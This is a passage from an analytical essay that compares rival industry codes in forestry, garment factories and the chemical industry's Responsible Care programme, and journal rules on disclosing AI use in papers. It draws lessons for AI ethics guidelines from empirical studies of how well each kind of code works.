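Unlike in the model, a forest owner can improve the forest to pass the audit. Suppose that spending 2 dollars a cubic metre on better management guarantees the strict label. If that label adds 8 dollars to the price, the owner gains 6 dollars by improving the forest, compared with 4 dollars from applying without improvements. If buyers confuse the labels and pay 5 dollars extra for either one, the same spending leaves 3 dollars, compared with 4.50 dollars from the lenient label without improvements. Buyers' confusion therefore changes the owner's choice of label and removes the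 reason to manage the forest better.

*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) tested the model on bodies that set technical standards. As the model predicts, sponsor-oriented bodies demanded fewer concessions from sponsors, and better standards tended to go to the more sponsor-friendly bodies. These are correlations across organisations, and they are consistent with users knowing what each body's approval is worth. That assumption is fair for engineers choosing a data format but much less safe for people buying timber.

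Lerner and Tirole's working paper *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* concludes that regulation cannot improve on sponsors' own choices for mildly attractive standards, and that partial regulation of attractive ones does harm. These policy conclusions also depend on the assumption that users read the labels correctly.

### What rivalry did to the standards

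On a hopeful view, competing codes make each other stricter. Activists compare the schemes in public, which embarrasses the companies that use the weaker one, and its owners tighten the text. Overdevest, a sociologist who asked in 2004 which strategies were most likely to spread high standards through the forest sector, has argued that rivalry between forestry schemes worked roughly like this. In Chile, for example, outside reviewers criticised an early version of CERTFOR, the industry's national standard, for its weak protection of natural forests, and the final version clearly limited clearing them. Heilmayr and Lambin (2016), in *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests*, suggest that the presence of FSC may explain the change.

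Other scholars saw the same schemes as a race to the bottom. Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, traced much of the disagreement to the word "strict", which scholars had used to mean scope, prescriptiveness or performance level. Scope is the range of issues a standard covers. Prescriptiveness is how far it sets mandatory requirements on those issues instead of leaving them to the owner. Performance level is how demanding a requirement is, for example the largest clear-cut it allows. Judge-Lord and his colleagues compared the American FSC standard with SFI's on 48 social and environmental issues from 2008 to 2016.

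Scope barely moved. The two programmes covered nearly the same issues throughout, and both added carbon emissions in 2010. Prescriptiveness rose in both but rose faster in FSC, a pattern they call "upwardly divergent". FSC's new requirements were also more likely to cost companies money, while many of SFI's may have benefited them. Some of the differences between the two programmes' requirements are large:

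| Issue | FSC in the United States | SFI |
|---|---|---|
| Turning forest into other land | Prohibited, except in limited areas with clear long-term conservation benefits | No specific policy |
| Old-growth forest | Map it, keep its oldest trees and restore a portion | Support and take part in conservation programmes |
| Endangered species | Survey for them or assume that they are present | Protect them at known sites |
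| Indigenous peoples | Obtain free, prior and informed consent | Have a written policy that commits to respecting their rights |
| Worker safety | Post guidelines, write safety into contracts, keep records | Commit in writing to federal safety law and train workers |

The endangered species row shows how much the difference can matter. An SFI owner who has never looked for a rare owl has no known site to protect, whereas an FSC owner must either search for the owl or act as if it were there.

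On this evidence, competition did not weaken the written standards. FSC added costly requirements while a cheaper rival was available, and SFI tightened its standard too. But the gap between the two standards grew, so an owner who wanted to avoid the costs had as much reason as before to choose SFI. Judge-Lord and colleagues compared only the texts, not how rigorously auditors apply them. Their comparison also ends in 2016, and FSC (2026) has since issued a 250-page standard for the lower 48 states.

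Together, the two programmes cover about a third of commercially harvested timberland in the United States, including most of what corporations own. Kadam (2022), in *A Multi-Level Approach for Assessing the Trends and Impacts*, found that both are associated with better environmental outcomes, with some qualifications. These associations may partly reflect the kind of owner who seeks a certificate.

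### The clothing industry, where enforcement weakened

Codes on working conditions in clothing factories developed differently. *Minding their own business?* (Fransen, 2010) studies eight organisations that oversee such codes, four American and four European. Seven of them competed for the same clothing brands and retailers. Fransen describes how written standards rose as more companies adopted codes inspired by the conventions of the International Labour Organization, while inspections became less independent because companies gained control over them.

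A 2006 agreement between two rival schemes raised the standards of one and damaged the standing of the other. The Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), run by European retailers, wanted the credibility of Social Accountability International (SAI), whose board included unions and campaigners. SAI risked losing its European clients to BSCI if it refused a deal. Under the agreement, BSCI turned the living wage from an aspiration into a requirement and dropped its easier entry level. SAI lost some of its standing as a result, because a global union federation and a labour rights group left its board. Retailers could now refer to a code that unions had helped negotiate without admitting unions to their own scheme.

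The organisations also tried to merge their codes. In 2004 five of them and an activist network, the Clean Clothes Campaign, began a joint project to test their methods in Turkish factories. They took almost a year to agree on a common labour standard, which they adopted only for the duration of the project. Some had hoped the trial would show whose inspections worked best, but by the end of 2006 the partners had dropped every comparison between their systems. A representative of one said that the trials were not meant to be a competition.

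Fransen blames timing and politics. By 2004 each organisation had staff, members and settled views, and could see what it would lose from a common system. A later article, *Why do private governance organizations not converge?* (2011), describes convergence in the garment industry as "virtually absent" and attributes this to lasting disagreement between the interest groups behind each organisation.

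Because there were so many codes, factories that supplied several brands had to deal with different standards and inspection systems, which led to confusion and mismanagement. British retailers and a consultancy responded with SEDEX, a database through which companies share audit results. SEDEX reduced duplicate audits, but only businesses could see the findings, so campaigners could not use them. Fransen's evidence, mainly from interviews and documents, shows how the codes and inspections changed but not whether factory workers were better off.

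Fransen (2018), in *Fragmented or cohesive transnational private regulation of sustainability standards*, classes forestry and clothing as fragmented and chemicals and electronics as cohesive. Fransen attributes the difference to the structure of each industry and the design of whichever organisation came first. Labels may explain why enforcement developed differently in forestry and clothing. Forestry schemes label products and need buyers to trust the label, as in Lerner and Tirole's model. Most of the clothing organisations issue no consumer label, so they have less reason to compete for the public's trust.

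### Three schemes on Chilean land

Heilmayr and Lambin measured what rival certification schemes achieved in Chile. By the late 1990s, timber companies there were clearing natural forest mainly to plant pine and eucalyptus. American retailers wanted more sustainable wood, and in response the main forestry trade association and several government-linked agencies wrote CERTFOR, which PEFC later endorsed. The two largest companies, Arauco and CMPC, sought CERTFOR certificates for most of their subsidiaries, while some other companies sought FSC certificates.

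In September 2002 the campaign group ForestEthics advertised in *The New York Times*, urging Americans to buy Chilean timber only if it had an FSC certificate. Home Depot, the American hardware chain, helped to bring campaigners and timber companies together, and in 2003 Arauco and CMPC promised ten environmental groups that they would stop clearing natural forest on their land. A third company signed a similar agreement in 2007, bringing the signatories' share of Chilean plantations to 64 per cent. The groups kept criticising CERTFOR, and Arauco and CMPC eventually pursued FSC certificates too. They had started with the industry's own code and moved towards the stricter one under pressure from their customers, much as Vogel's argument about strict markets would suggest.

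Chile had three overlapping schemes: FSC, CERTFOR and a 2003 agreement known as the Joint Solutions Project. All three banned the conversion of natural forest to plantations and called for third-party monitoring. FSC also restricted certificates for plantations on land that had been natural forest before 1994. Because the schemes shared the same central rule, Heilmayr and Lambin could evaluate all three with the same measure, the share of natural forest that a property converted each year.

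The study used matched difference-in-differences to estimate a scheme's causal effect. It paired properties in the scheme with similar properties outside it, based on features such as land quality, distance to markets and the profit a plantation would bring. It then compared how much the conversion rate had changed in each group between 1986–2001 and 2001–2011. If the rate fell from 3 per cent a year to 2 on certified land, and from 3 to 2.5 on similar uncertified land, the estimated effect would be a reduction of half a percentage point, since the other half would have happened anyway.

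Before 2001, the average property converted 2.35 per cent of its natural forest a year. Properties in any of the schemes converted 0.34 percentage points less a year than they otherwise would have, with a margin of error of 0.29, which is a cut of between 2 and 23 per cent. FSC alone reduced conversion by 0.87 points and the Joint Solutions Project alone by 0.51. CERTFOR was the least effective, with no significant reduction of its own.

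None of the schemes came close to the zero conversion that its text required. Together they saved about 3,800 hectares, while owners converted 124,000 hectares over the 25 years. The second period starts two years before the 2003 agreement, so the figures understate how well companies complied after signing.

Some properties were in one scheme and others in two or three, so Heilmayr and Lambin could also estimate something close to C(n) − C(1), the effect of adding codes to the first. They found no evidence that combining schemes helped. In most versions of the analysis, land under FSC alone improved more than land under both FSC and the Joint Solutions Project. One version did suggest that adding FSC to the other two schemes brought a further reduction, but the total was still smaller than the sum of the schemes' separate effects.

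One suggested explanation is that the schemes interfered with one another, but the companies themselves may also explain the result. The Joint Solutions Project covered the firms that campaigners had singled out because they cleared the most forest, and Arauco and CMPC also held CERTFOR certificates. Their properties may have responded less because of who owned them. Matching similar pieces of land only partly addresses this problem, and the pooled result is no longer statistically significant in one version of the analysis that allows for properties of the same company behaving alike.

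Selection could also make FSC look more effective than it was, because its early members were already clearing less forest and had chosen to work with environmental groups. The method removes any fixed difference between owners, but it cannot rule out that FSC's members were already improving faster. Heilmayr and Lambin note that FSC, which involved the most collaboration between companies and campaigners, did best, and CERTFOR, which involved the least, did worst. With only three schemes to compare, they do not claim that collaboration was the cause.

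A lenient code may still have been useful as a first step. *The impacts of forest certification for Chilean forestry businesses* reports that both certificates encouraged companies to obey the law, and that FSC went beyond legal compliance and deepened changes CERTFOR had begun.

### No measurable effect in Mexico

Evidence from Mexico shows that a strict label may change little when the wrong forests get it. *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2015) studies FSC certificates there from 2001 to 2012. Communities manage most Mexican forests, under government logging permits. The study has usable records for 64 forests that were certified at some point and 2,946 that never were, and it uses satellite data to measure how much of each forest disappeared every year.

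Their method resembled the one used in Chile. They compared each certified forest with up to four uncertified ones in the same region that had been about as likely to seek a certificate. They also controlled for permanent differences between forests and for events that affected all of them in a given year. They looked for effects over the whole life of the certificate, over its first five years, in each year after the award, and in the two years beforehand, when owners might have been preparing for the audit. They found no effect on deforestation distinguishable from zero in any of these tests.

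This result does not prove that certification had no effect. The data contain only 457 certified forest-years out of about 18,100, and in some cases the certificate covered only part of the forest, which would dilute any improvement. Blackman and colleagues also note that certification may have changed forest management in ways that tree loss does not capture. An earlier analysis by Blackman gives some reason to doubt this, because most of the more than 1,000 corrections that auditors demanded from 35 Mexican forests concerned minor procedural matters.

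The choice of forests probably explains much of the result. Early promoters of FSC in Mexico concentrated on communities that already managed their land well, so there was little clearing to prevent. In Chile, the land in the three schemes had been losing natural forest at more than twice the average rate for the centre of the country, and foreign customers were watching. Mexican owners also gave up their certificates easily. Of at least 100 forests certified since 1996, only 48 were still certified when the study came out.

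Results elsewhere are mixed. Blackman and colleagues found only six earlier studies that tried to account for the fact that well-run forests are more likely to seek certificates. One, in Indonesia, found that FSC certificates reduced deforestation but left more gaps in the remaining forest. Another, in Sweden, found that neither FSC nor its rival PEFC reduced violations of the rules that protect valuable habitats. Studies that did not account for who seeks certificates generally reported better results, which suggests that much of the apparent success of certificates comes from this difference in who applies.

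### Certificates in European law

Governments have used forest certificates to support public rules that they struggled to write or enforce. Chile's native forest law spent 15 years in parliament before it passed in 2007. Mexico's environment ministry, short of inspectors, offered forest owners incentives to obtain FSC certificates.

The European Union has gone furthest in bringing certificates into binding law. Its Timber Regulation, adopted in 2010, bans the sale of illegally harvested wood and requires importers to assess the risk that their timber is illegal. Importers may count a certificate as evidence if the scheme checks compliance with the laws of the country of harvest. Because the assessment concerns only legality, an importer whose sole aim is to comply gains nothing from FSC's extra requirements and may as well buy wood with the cheaper label.

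The Deforestation Regulation, adopted in 2023 to replace it, requires more. Companies must show that wood and other goods, such as soya, cocoa and palm oil, do not come from land deforested after 2020, and must give the location of the plot. For wood, the regulation also rules out certain kinds of forest degradation, including the conversion of natural forest to plantations, which all three Chilean schemes had banned. Legislators have postponed the regulation's start more than once. Certificates again count as supplementary information for the risk assessment, but they do not relieve the importer of responsibility if the wood turns out to break the rules.

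Lawmakers thus accepted third-party certification as a source of evidence but did not adopt any scheme's standard as the legal test. The regulation's ban on conversion and its cut-off date resemble FSC's rules, but the regulation does not mention any private scheme, and the similarity could also come from a shared concern about conversion.

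## The chemical industry's Responsible Care code

American chemical companies had only one industry code, Responsible Care, while forest owners could choose between rival codes. Responsible Care began in 1989, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had been collecting reports of toxic emissions from individual plants since 1987. Researchers could therefore compare companies that followed the code with companies that did not, both before and after it began.

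### The response to Bhopal

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and a leak at one of the company's plants in West Virginia followed. The accidents hurt the whole industry's reputation, because most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. A company that ran its own plants well could still face boycotts or new regulation because of someone else's accident. Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade association codes, notes that they have emerged only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider unsafe.

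In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The association's roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices on subjects such as emergency planning, worker safety, transport and pollution prevention.

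The codes listed what companies had to manage but set no level of performance. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify how large the reduction should be. As King and Lenox point out, a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. A company could therefore choose an easy way to comply and remain in the program.

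Each member assessed its own progress once a year, with no outside check, and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the code, but it had never expelled one. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law also limited how far companies could punish one another.

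### Members compared with non-members

Scholars disagreed about whether such a code could work. Many economists expected companies to sign it and do nothing. Others thought that embarrassment in front of fellow executives, new professional norms and shared technical advice could change behaviour without formal penalties. King and Lenox tested both views using data on about 1,500 companies and 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. Fewer than a tenth of the companies were members, but they owned about a third of the plants.

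They took emissions of 246 chemicals from the EPA's Toxics Release Inventory, a public database, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They based the weights on the size of accidental spill that requires emergency action. That size is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

Large plants usually emit more than small ones, and some products are much dirtier to make than others. To control for both, King and Lenox calculated a plant's expected emissions from its number of employees, separately for each narrow sector and each year. They scored every plant by how far its emissions were above or below that amount. If plants with 200 employees in one sector typically emit 1,000 weighted pounds, a plant of that size that emits 1,500 would get a bad score, and one that emits 700 would get a good one.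 A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

Members improved their scores more slowly than non-members after 1990. The difference was statistically significant in the basic analysis, for both companies and plants. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between companies, the estimates still showed slower improvement among members but were no longer significant. That comparison relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them, since membership grew only from 130 to 160. King and Lenox conclude that the code probably did not speed up improvement, and that the evidence for harm is weaker.

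They also looked at total emissions before and after 1990. The rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points a year, while the rate for members rose by only about two, possibly because the code drew public attention to the companies outside it. If so, the code may have reduced pollution among non-members, a benefit that a comparison between the two groups would miss. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so members did improve, but no faster than non-members.

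### Who joined and who stayed out

Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members, and so were companies in dirtier sectors. Economists call this adverse selection. When an organisation does not screen its members, companies with the worst records gain most from joining. After an accident, for example, a company could cite its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice.

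An example shows why enforcement matters. Suppose the protection that membership gives is worth 6 million dollars a year to a dirty company and 2 million to a clean one, while following the code would cost them 10 million and 1 million respectively. If nobody checks, both can join without following the code, and the dirty company gains three times as much as the clean one. If the association expels members that do not comply, the dirty company would lose 4 million by joining, so it stays out, while the clean company still gains 1 million.

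King and Lenox's evidence for adverse selection into the code itself is less clear, however. Companies that joined after 1990 looked much like existing members, and dirty companies did not rush to sign up. Many members had belonged to the association before the code existed, when it was mainly a lobbying organisation, so the code may have inherited dirty members instead of attracting them.

Free riding is the opposite problem. A chemical company outside the association benefits from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, reports that the outsiders tended to be small or to make few chemicals. Large chemical specialists such as Dow and DuPont had so much to lose from a bad reputation that they had reason to support the code anyway. Members could also free-ride by making little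 effort.

Lenox and Nash compared Responsible Care with three other trade association programmes, using a sample of more than 4,000 companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. At least one programme tended to attract dirtier companies, a problem known as adverse selection, and another tended to attract cleaner ones. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that did not comply, while the less successful ones had no such history. Lenox offers expulsion only as a likely explanation, because four programmes are too few to rule out others.

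### Separating the code from the companies that chose it

Forest certificates often looked more effective than they were because well-run forests were more likely to seek them. Adverse selection can bias results the other way. If companies that struggle to cut pollution are more likely to join, members will look worse than non-members even if the code helps them.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by using factors that make a company more likely to join but do not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. A company joins with all its plants. If Dow faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs it less because it has to do some of the work anyway, but its membership also covers a plant in Louisiana that faces no such pressure. The characteristics of a company's other plants can therefore help predict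 membership without directly changing emissions at the plant being studied. For companies with only one plant, they used other predictors, including whether the company had belonged to the association before the code began.

Their final estimates, published in 2013, cover 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Plants whose owners belonged to Responsible Care emitted 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants whose owners did not. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so the difference equals nearly four years of reductions at that rate.

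The exact size of this estimate deserves less weight than its direction. An earlier draft, with 2,735 plants, mostly found no statistically significant effect on pollution per employee, and its main estimate ranged from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. In that draft, a simple comparison showed members polluting about 20 per cent more per employee than non-members, but correcting for which companies had joined removed most of the gap. The method also assumes that plants in the same company do not share cleaner technology. If Dow applied what it learned in New Jersey to Louisiana, the comparison would be biased.

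### Fewer accidents

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), found a much better result for accidents, which the code also covered. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, but even that implies savings of 180 million dollars a year. These reductions came before the association required any outside checks.

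The difference between accidents and emissions fits companies' reason for adopting the code. An explosion makes the news and harms every company in the industry, while steady emissions from one plant rarely do. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one company's accident did more harm to other chemical companies after the industry's crisis, and less once the code existed. Members therefore had a shared interest in preventing accidents and a much weaker one in cutting routine pollution. The code also protected their reputations whether or not they polluted less.

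### What outside auditors changed

King and Lenox suggested that independent outsiders would have to check compliance and impose penalties. King says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal government report credited this research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. When the Duke Chronicle reported the findings in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification.

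*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes how the association changed its checks on members. In 1996 it introduced voluntary peer review, which did not look at emission levels or report legal violations. In 2002 it announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member's management system. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits.

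The association was also responding to changes in the law. By 2002 government rules covered 75 per cent of the activities in the original codes, up from 13 per cent in 1988. The code may have served as a baseline for these rules, or the same accidents may have prompted both. The association was founded in 1872 to keep regulation away, but the code did not do so.

Researchers could test the effect of the certification requirement because it applied to all members at about the same time. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared changes in emissions after 2005 at members' plants and other chemical plants, and found no statistically discernible effect of certification. The 2013 draft had found some signs of faster reductions in 2009 and 2010, so a delayed effect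 is possible. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used the same approach on 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents.

One likely reason is that auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but the standard did not require any particular level of emissions. A company with modest goals and good records could pass. Auditors of Mexican forests had a similar problem, since most of the corrections they demanded were procedural. Certification may also have come too late to matter much, after 15 years of the code and a large increase in regulation.

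### The better record of ISO 14001

ISO 14001, the International Organization for Standardization's environmental management standard, was designed to include outside audits. It is also a standard for management systems and sets no emission limits, yet several studies have found that it works. The chemical association modelled its own certification on ISO 14001.

Vidovic and colleagues review this research in their 2013 draft. They give little weight to several early favourable studies, which relied on surveys of companies that already had the certificate or had other weaknesses in method. The two studies they consider most systematic, by Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash in 2005 and by Michael Toffel in 2006, compared certified and uncertified plants over time and found that certified plants reduced their emissions more. Michael Russo found in 2009 that plants that adopted the standard early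 had lower emissions, and that emissions fell further the longer a plant held the certificate. In contrast, King and colleagues found in 2005 that certification was not associated with lower emissions and mainly informed outsiders that a company was working on its management system.

Part of the difference may come from who gets certified. Plants choose to apply for ISO 14001, and Toffel and Russo both suggest that environmental leaders apply early. Potoski, Prakash and Toffel tried to allow for this, but it is hard to identify plants that were about to improve anyway. The chemical association required all its members to get certified, including reluctant ones, so Responsible Care is the better test of what an audit adds when a company has not asked for it. ISO 14001 may still help companies that want to improve, in which case both sets of findings would be correct.

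The two standards eventually overlapped, so the association let companies obtain a combined certificate, RC14001, that satisfied both and spared them a second audit. The standards had converged on the actions they required, which the AI ethics principles mostly had not.

### One code, and data that AI lacks

Responsible Care had no direct rival during the years that King and Lenox studied. ISO 14001 was only beginning to reach American plants, and neither it nor the principles of the Coalition for Environmentally Responsible Economies, an environmental group, was a code for the chemical industry. The weak results for pollution therefore cannot be due to confusion between codes or to companies switching to an easier one. In the earlier notation, the studies estimate C(1) − C(0), the effect of the first code, and find that it was about zero or worse for emissions. If an AI code with several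 rivals also fails, the number of codes may not be the reason.

The comparison with AI is weak in one important way, because chemical plants had to report their toxic releases publicly whether or not their owners had joined the code, while most conduct covered by AI guidelines, such as how carefully a company tests a model, leaves no comparable public record. Without the plants' reports, nobody could have discovered that members were improving no faster than other companies, and King and Lenox say that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. The association's members still report to the inventory. The American Chemistry Council's *Protecting the Environment* reports that their emissions of hazardous air pollutants fell by 6 per cent from 2017 to 2023, but it does not compare them with non-members.

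The reports also put pressure on the companies. Non-members' emissions were public too, so the studies measure what the code added to compulsory disclosure. AI companies face less pressure from published data, so an AI code might achieve more than Responsible Care did. King and Lenox's theory suggests the opposite, because they argue that a code can act as a smoke screen, making good and bad companies look alike, only while outsiders cannot measure what each company does.

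King and Lenox contrast the chemical code with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American reactor operators regulate themselves. By one detailed account, the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. It had few members, and regulation limited competition between them. It could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency. After the institute shared its assessment of one plant, the commission inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. Frontier AI companies are also few, but they compete much harder than the reactor operators did.

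## Journal and conference rules on disclosing AI use

Most conduct that AI guidelines address leaves no public record, but academic writing does. A published paper's wording may carry statistical traces of a language model, and any statement about AI use usually appears in the same document. Researchers can therefore compare what authors did with what they declared, much as King and Lenox compared chemical plants' emissions with their owners' membership of Responsible Care. Nearly every journal with a policy lets authors use AI for writing and requires only that they disclose it.

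### Several rules for one manuscript

Two bodies advise medical journal editors on disclosing AI use. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, it asks authors to disclose which tool they used and for what purpose, and asks journals to have their own policies. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors in all fields, tells authors in *Authorship and AI tools* to use the methods section or a similar one to describe the tool and how they used it.

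Publishers and journals then write their own versions, which differ even on minor uses such as grammar checking. The JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, does not require authors to disclose grammar and spelling checks. For drafting, translation or literature searches, it asks for the software's name, version and manufacturer, the dates of use, and a description of how authors applied it. The network issued these terms in August 2026, according to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026). The *BC Medical Journal* wants authors to describe their use of AI in both a cover letter and the acknowledgements. The *Philippine Journal of Otolaryngology Head and Neck Surgery* also asks for the full prompt, with its time and date. The *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions* asks for no disclosure because its staff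 cannot screen for AI consistently.

Learned societies also set rules for their meetings. Under the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2025) guidelines for abstracts, authors describe AI used in the study in the methods section and disclose AI-generated text in a sentence at the end.

Authors normally submit a manuscript to one journal at a time, so they seldom have to follow two journals' rules at once. But if one journal rejects the paper, the next may ask for prompts or dates that the authors never recorded. Oxford University Press' *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026) reports that only 36 per cent of the more than 2,600 researchers surveyed keep records of their AI use.

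### Estimating how much AI wrote

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, by the Peking University researchers He and Bu (2025), is the largest study of these rules. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in 2026. It covers 5,114 journals, all in the top quarter of their subject categories, and 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. He and Bu collected the journals' policies in January 2025, had two language models classify them, and settled disagreements by hand. They found that about 70 per cent of the journals had a policy. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 prohibited AI use, and two allowed it without compulsory disclosure. The other 1,529 journals had no identifiable policy. By October 2025 almost 800 more journals had begun to require disclosure.

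He and Bu estimated how much text came from AI by comparing the adjectives in abstracts with those that people and language models typically use. For example, if "pivotal" made up 2 of every 1,000 adjectives in human abstracts and 12 of every 1,000 in AI-written ones, a month's abstracts with 4 per 1,000 would match a mixture of 80 per cent human and 20 per cent AI text. The method fits all the adjectives at once and finds the mixture that makes the observed counts most likely. It gives an estimate for a group of papers and cannot identify which of them used AI. Two other word-based methods produced nearly the same trend, while results from ZeroGPT, a commercial detector, matched it less closely.

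AI-written text rose sharply from 2023 in journals with and without AI policies. He and Bu found no significant difference between the two groups' monthly growth rates, either overall or within any broad discipline. Bu told The Scientist that researchers are "voting with their keyboards" (Bradford, *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*).

A rule that requires disclosure does not ask anyone to use less AI, so the similar growth in AI use cannot show that authors ignore the rule. If every author at a journal used AI and declared it, compliance would be perfect, yet the journal would count as a failure in this comparison. Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026) nevertheless takes the similar growth as a sign that authors ignore disclosure requirements. Only the 27 journals with a ban were trying to reduce AI use, and they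 are too few to analyse separately.

The comparison is more informative about forum shopping. If authors who relied on AI had moved to journals without rules, AI text should have grown faster there. Average growth was slightly higher in those journals, but the gap was well within what chance would produce. Authors also have little reason to pick a journal for its AI policy when disclosure takes only a sentence or two and nobody checks. The study does not estimate the effect of having more than one code. A journal without its own policy may still follow COPE or ICMJE, so even the group "without policies" may have some guidance.

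### Seventy-six disclosures

He and Bu also obtained the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023. They searched for phrases that might declare AI use, then used a language model to separate statements about writing from descriptions of AI used in experiments. Only 76 papers, about 0.1 per cent, disclosed using AI to help with writing. The rate rose from about 0.01 per cent in early 2023 to 0.43 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, when the estimated share of AI content was still about 40 times higher.

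He and Bu suggest that policies may be moving some researchers towards disclosure. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, points out that their analysis does not establish this. Disclosure could also have risen because more authors were using AI and so had something to declare, or because attitudes relaxed regardless of what journals required. He and Bu did not know when each journal had introduced its policy, so they could not compare disclosure before and after.

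The number of disclosures is also tiny. The sample has about 10,000 papers for each quarter of 2023, so a rate of 0.01 per cent means roughly one paper. It has 4,513 papers for 2025, so 0.43 per cent means at most 19. Two-thirds of all the disclosures appeared in journals with policies, but 70 per cent of the journals had policies. If the sampled papers were spread across journals in about that proportion, authors disclosed AI use no more often in journals with policies than in those without. He and Bu do not report how the papers were spread, so this is only a rough check. The figures may understate the policies' effect, since many papers published in early 2025 were submitted months before, perhaps under older rules.

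The study's method cannot distinguish light use from heavy use. An author who has a chatbot polish every sentence may leave many typical chatbot adjectives in the text and still owe no disclosure under some rules. The publisher John Benjamins, for example, permits certain uses without any statement. A formulaic style or a non-native speaker's phrasing may also have raised the estimate, and the method cannot detect this. A few journals collect disclosures through cover letters or submission forms, which readers do not see. The ratio of 40 to 1 is therefore a poor measure of how many authors broke a rule. It also compares a share of text with a share of papers, so it does not strictly mean that 40 authors used AI for each one who disclosed it.

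### Journals that ask every author

Since 2023 the JAMA Network has required every author to answer a question about using AI to create or edit the manuscript. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found that authors declared AI use for 2.7 per cent of 82,829 manuscripts between September 2023 and May 2025. The monthly rate rose from 1.6 to 4.2 per cent. Their later reply, *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions*, gives a peak of 6 per cent.

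BMJ Group, a British medical publisher, made disclosure of AI use compulsory in April 2024. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, found that 5.7 per cent of 25,114 manuscripts declared AI use in the following months. They contrast this with surveys in which 50 to 76 per cent of researchers say they use AI. The surveys ask about research in general rather than a particular manuscript, so the true gap is probably smaller, though it is unlikely to disappear.

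Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues looked directly for undisclosed AI text by running a commercial detector over 7,251 articles in *JAMA Network Open* from January 2022 to March 2025 (*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, 2026). The detector flagged 195 articles as more than 10 per cent AI-generated, and only six of those, or 3.1 per cent, disclosed AI help with writing. It had flagged up to 2.2 per cent of articles in some months before chatbots became popular, so some of the 195 are probably false alarms. Even if a third were false alarms, fewer than one in twenty of the rest disclosed AI help. The detector did not flag nine other articles that disclosed AI use, possibly because they fell below the 10 per cent threshold.

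### Conferences that copy their rules

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, where the rules are more alike. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) examined 65 leading conferences and found that 35 had disclosure policies. Twenty-nine of these borrow closely from the policies of four learned societies, and 21 link to, mention or quote the authorship policy of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), whose ethics code McNamara and colleagues tested. The societies have changed their policies between one and four times since 2023, mostly in minor ways, while AI tools have become far more capable.

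The rules converge because conferences copy the same texts, which spares authors from learning 35 separate rules, but the common text is vague. The ACM requires full disclosure of AI-generated content and offers a sample sentence that lists "text, tables, graphs, code, data, citations, etc." The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers require authors to disclose any use. None of the four societies specifies what details a disclosure must contain, so a conference that copies one of these texts leaves this unspecified too.

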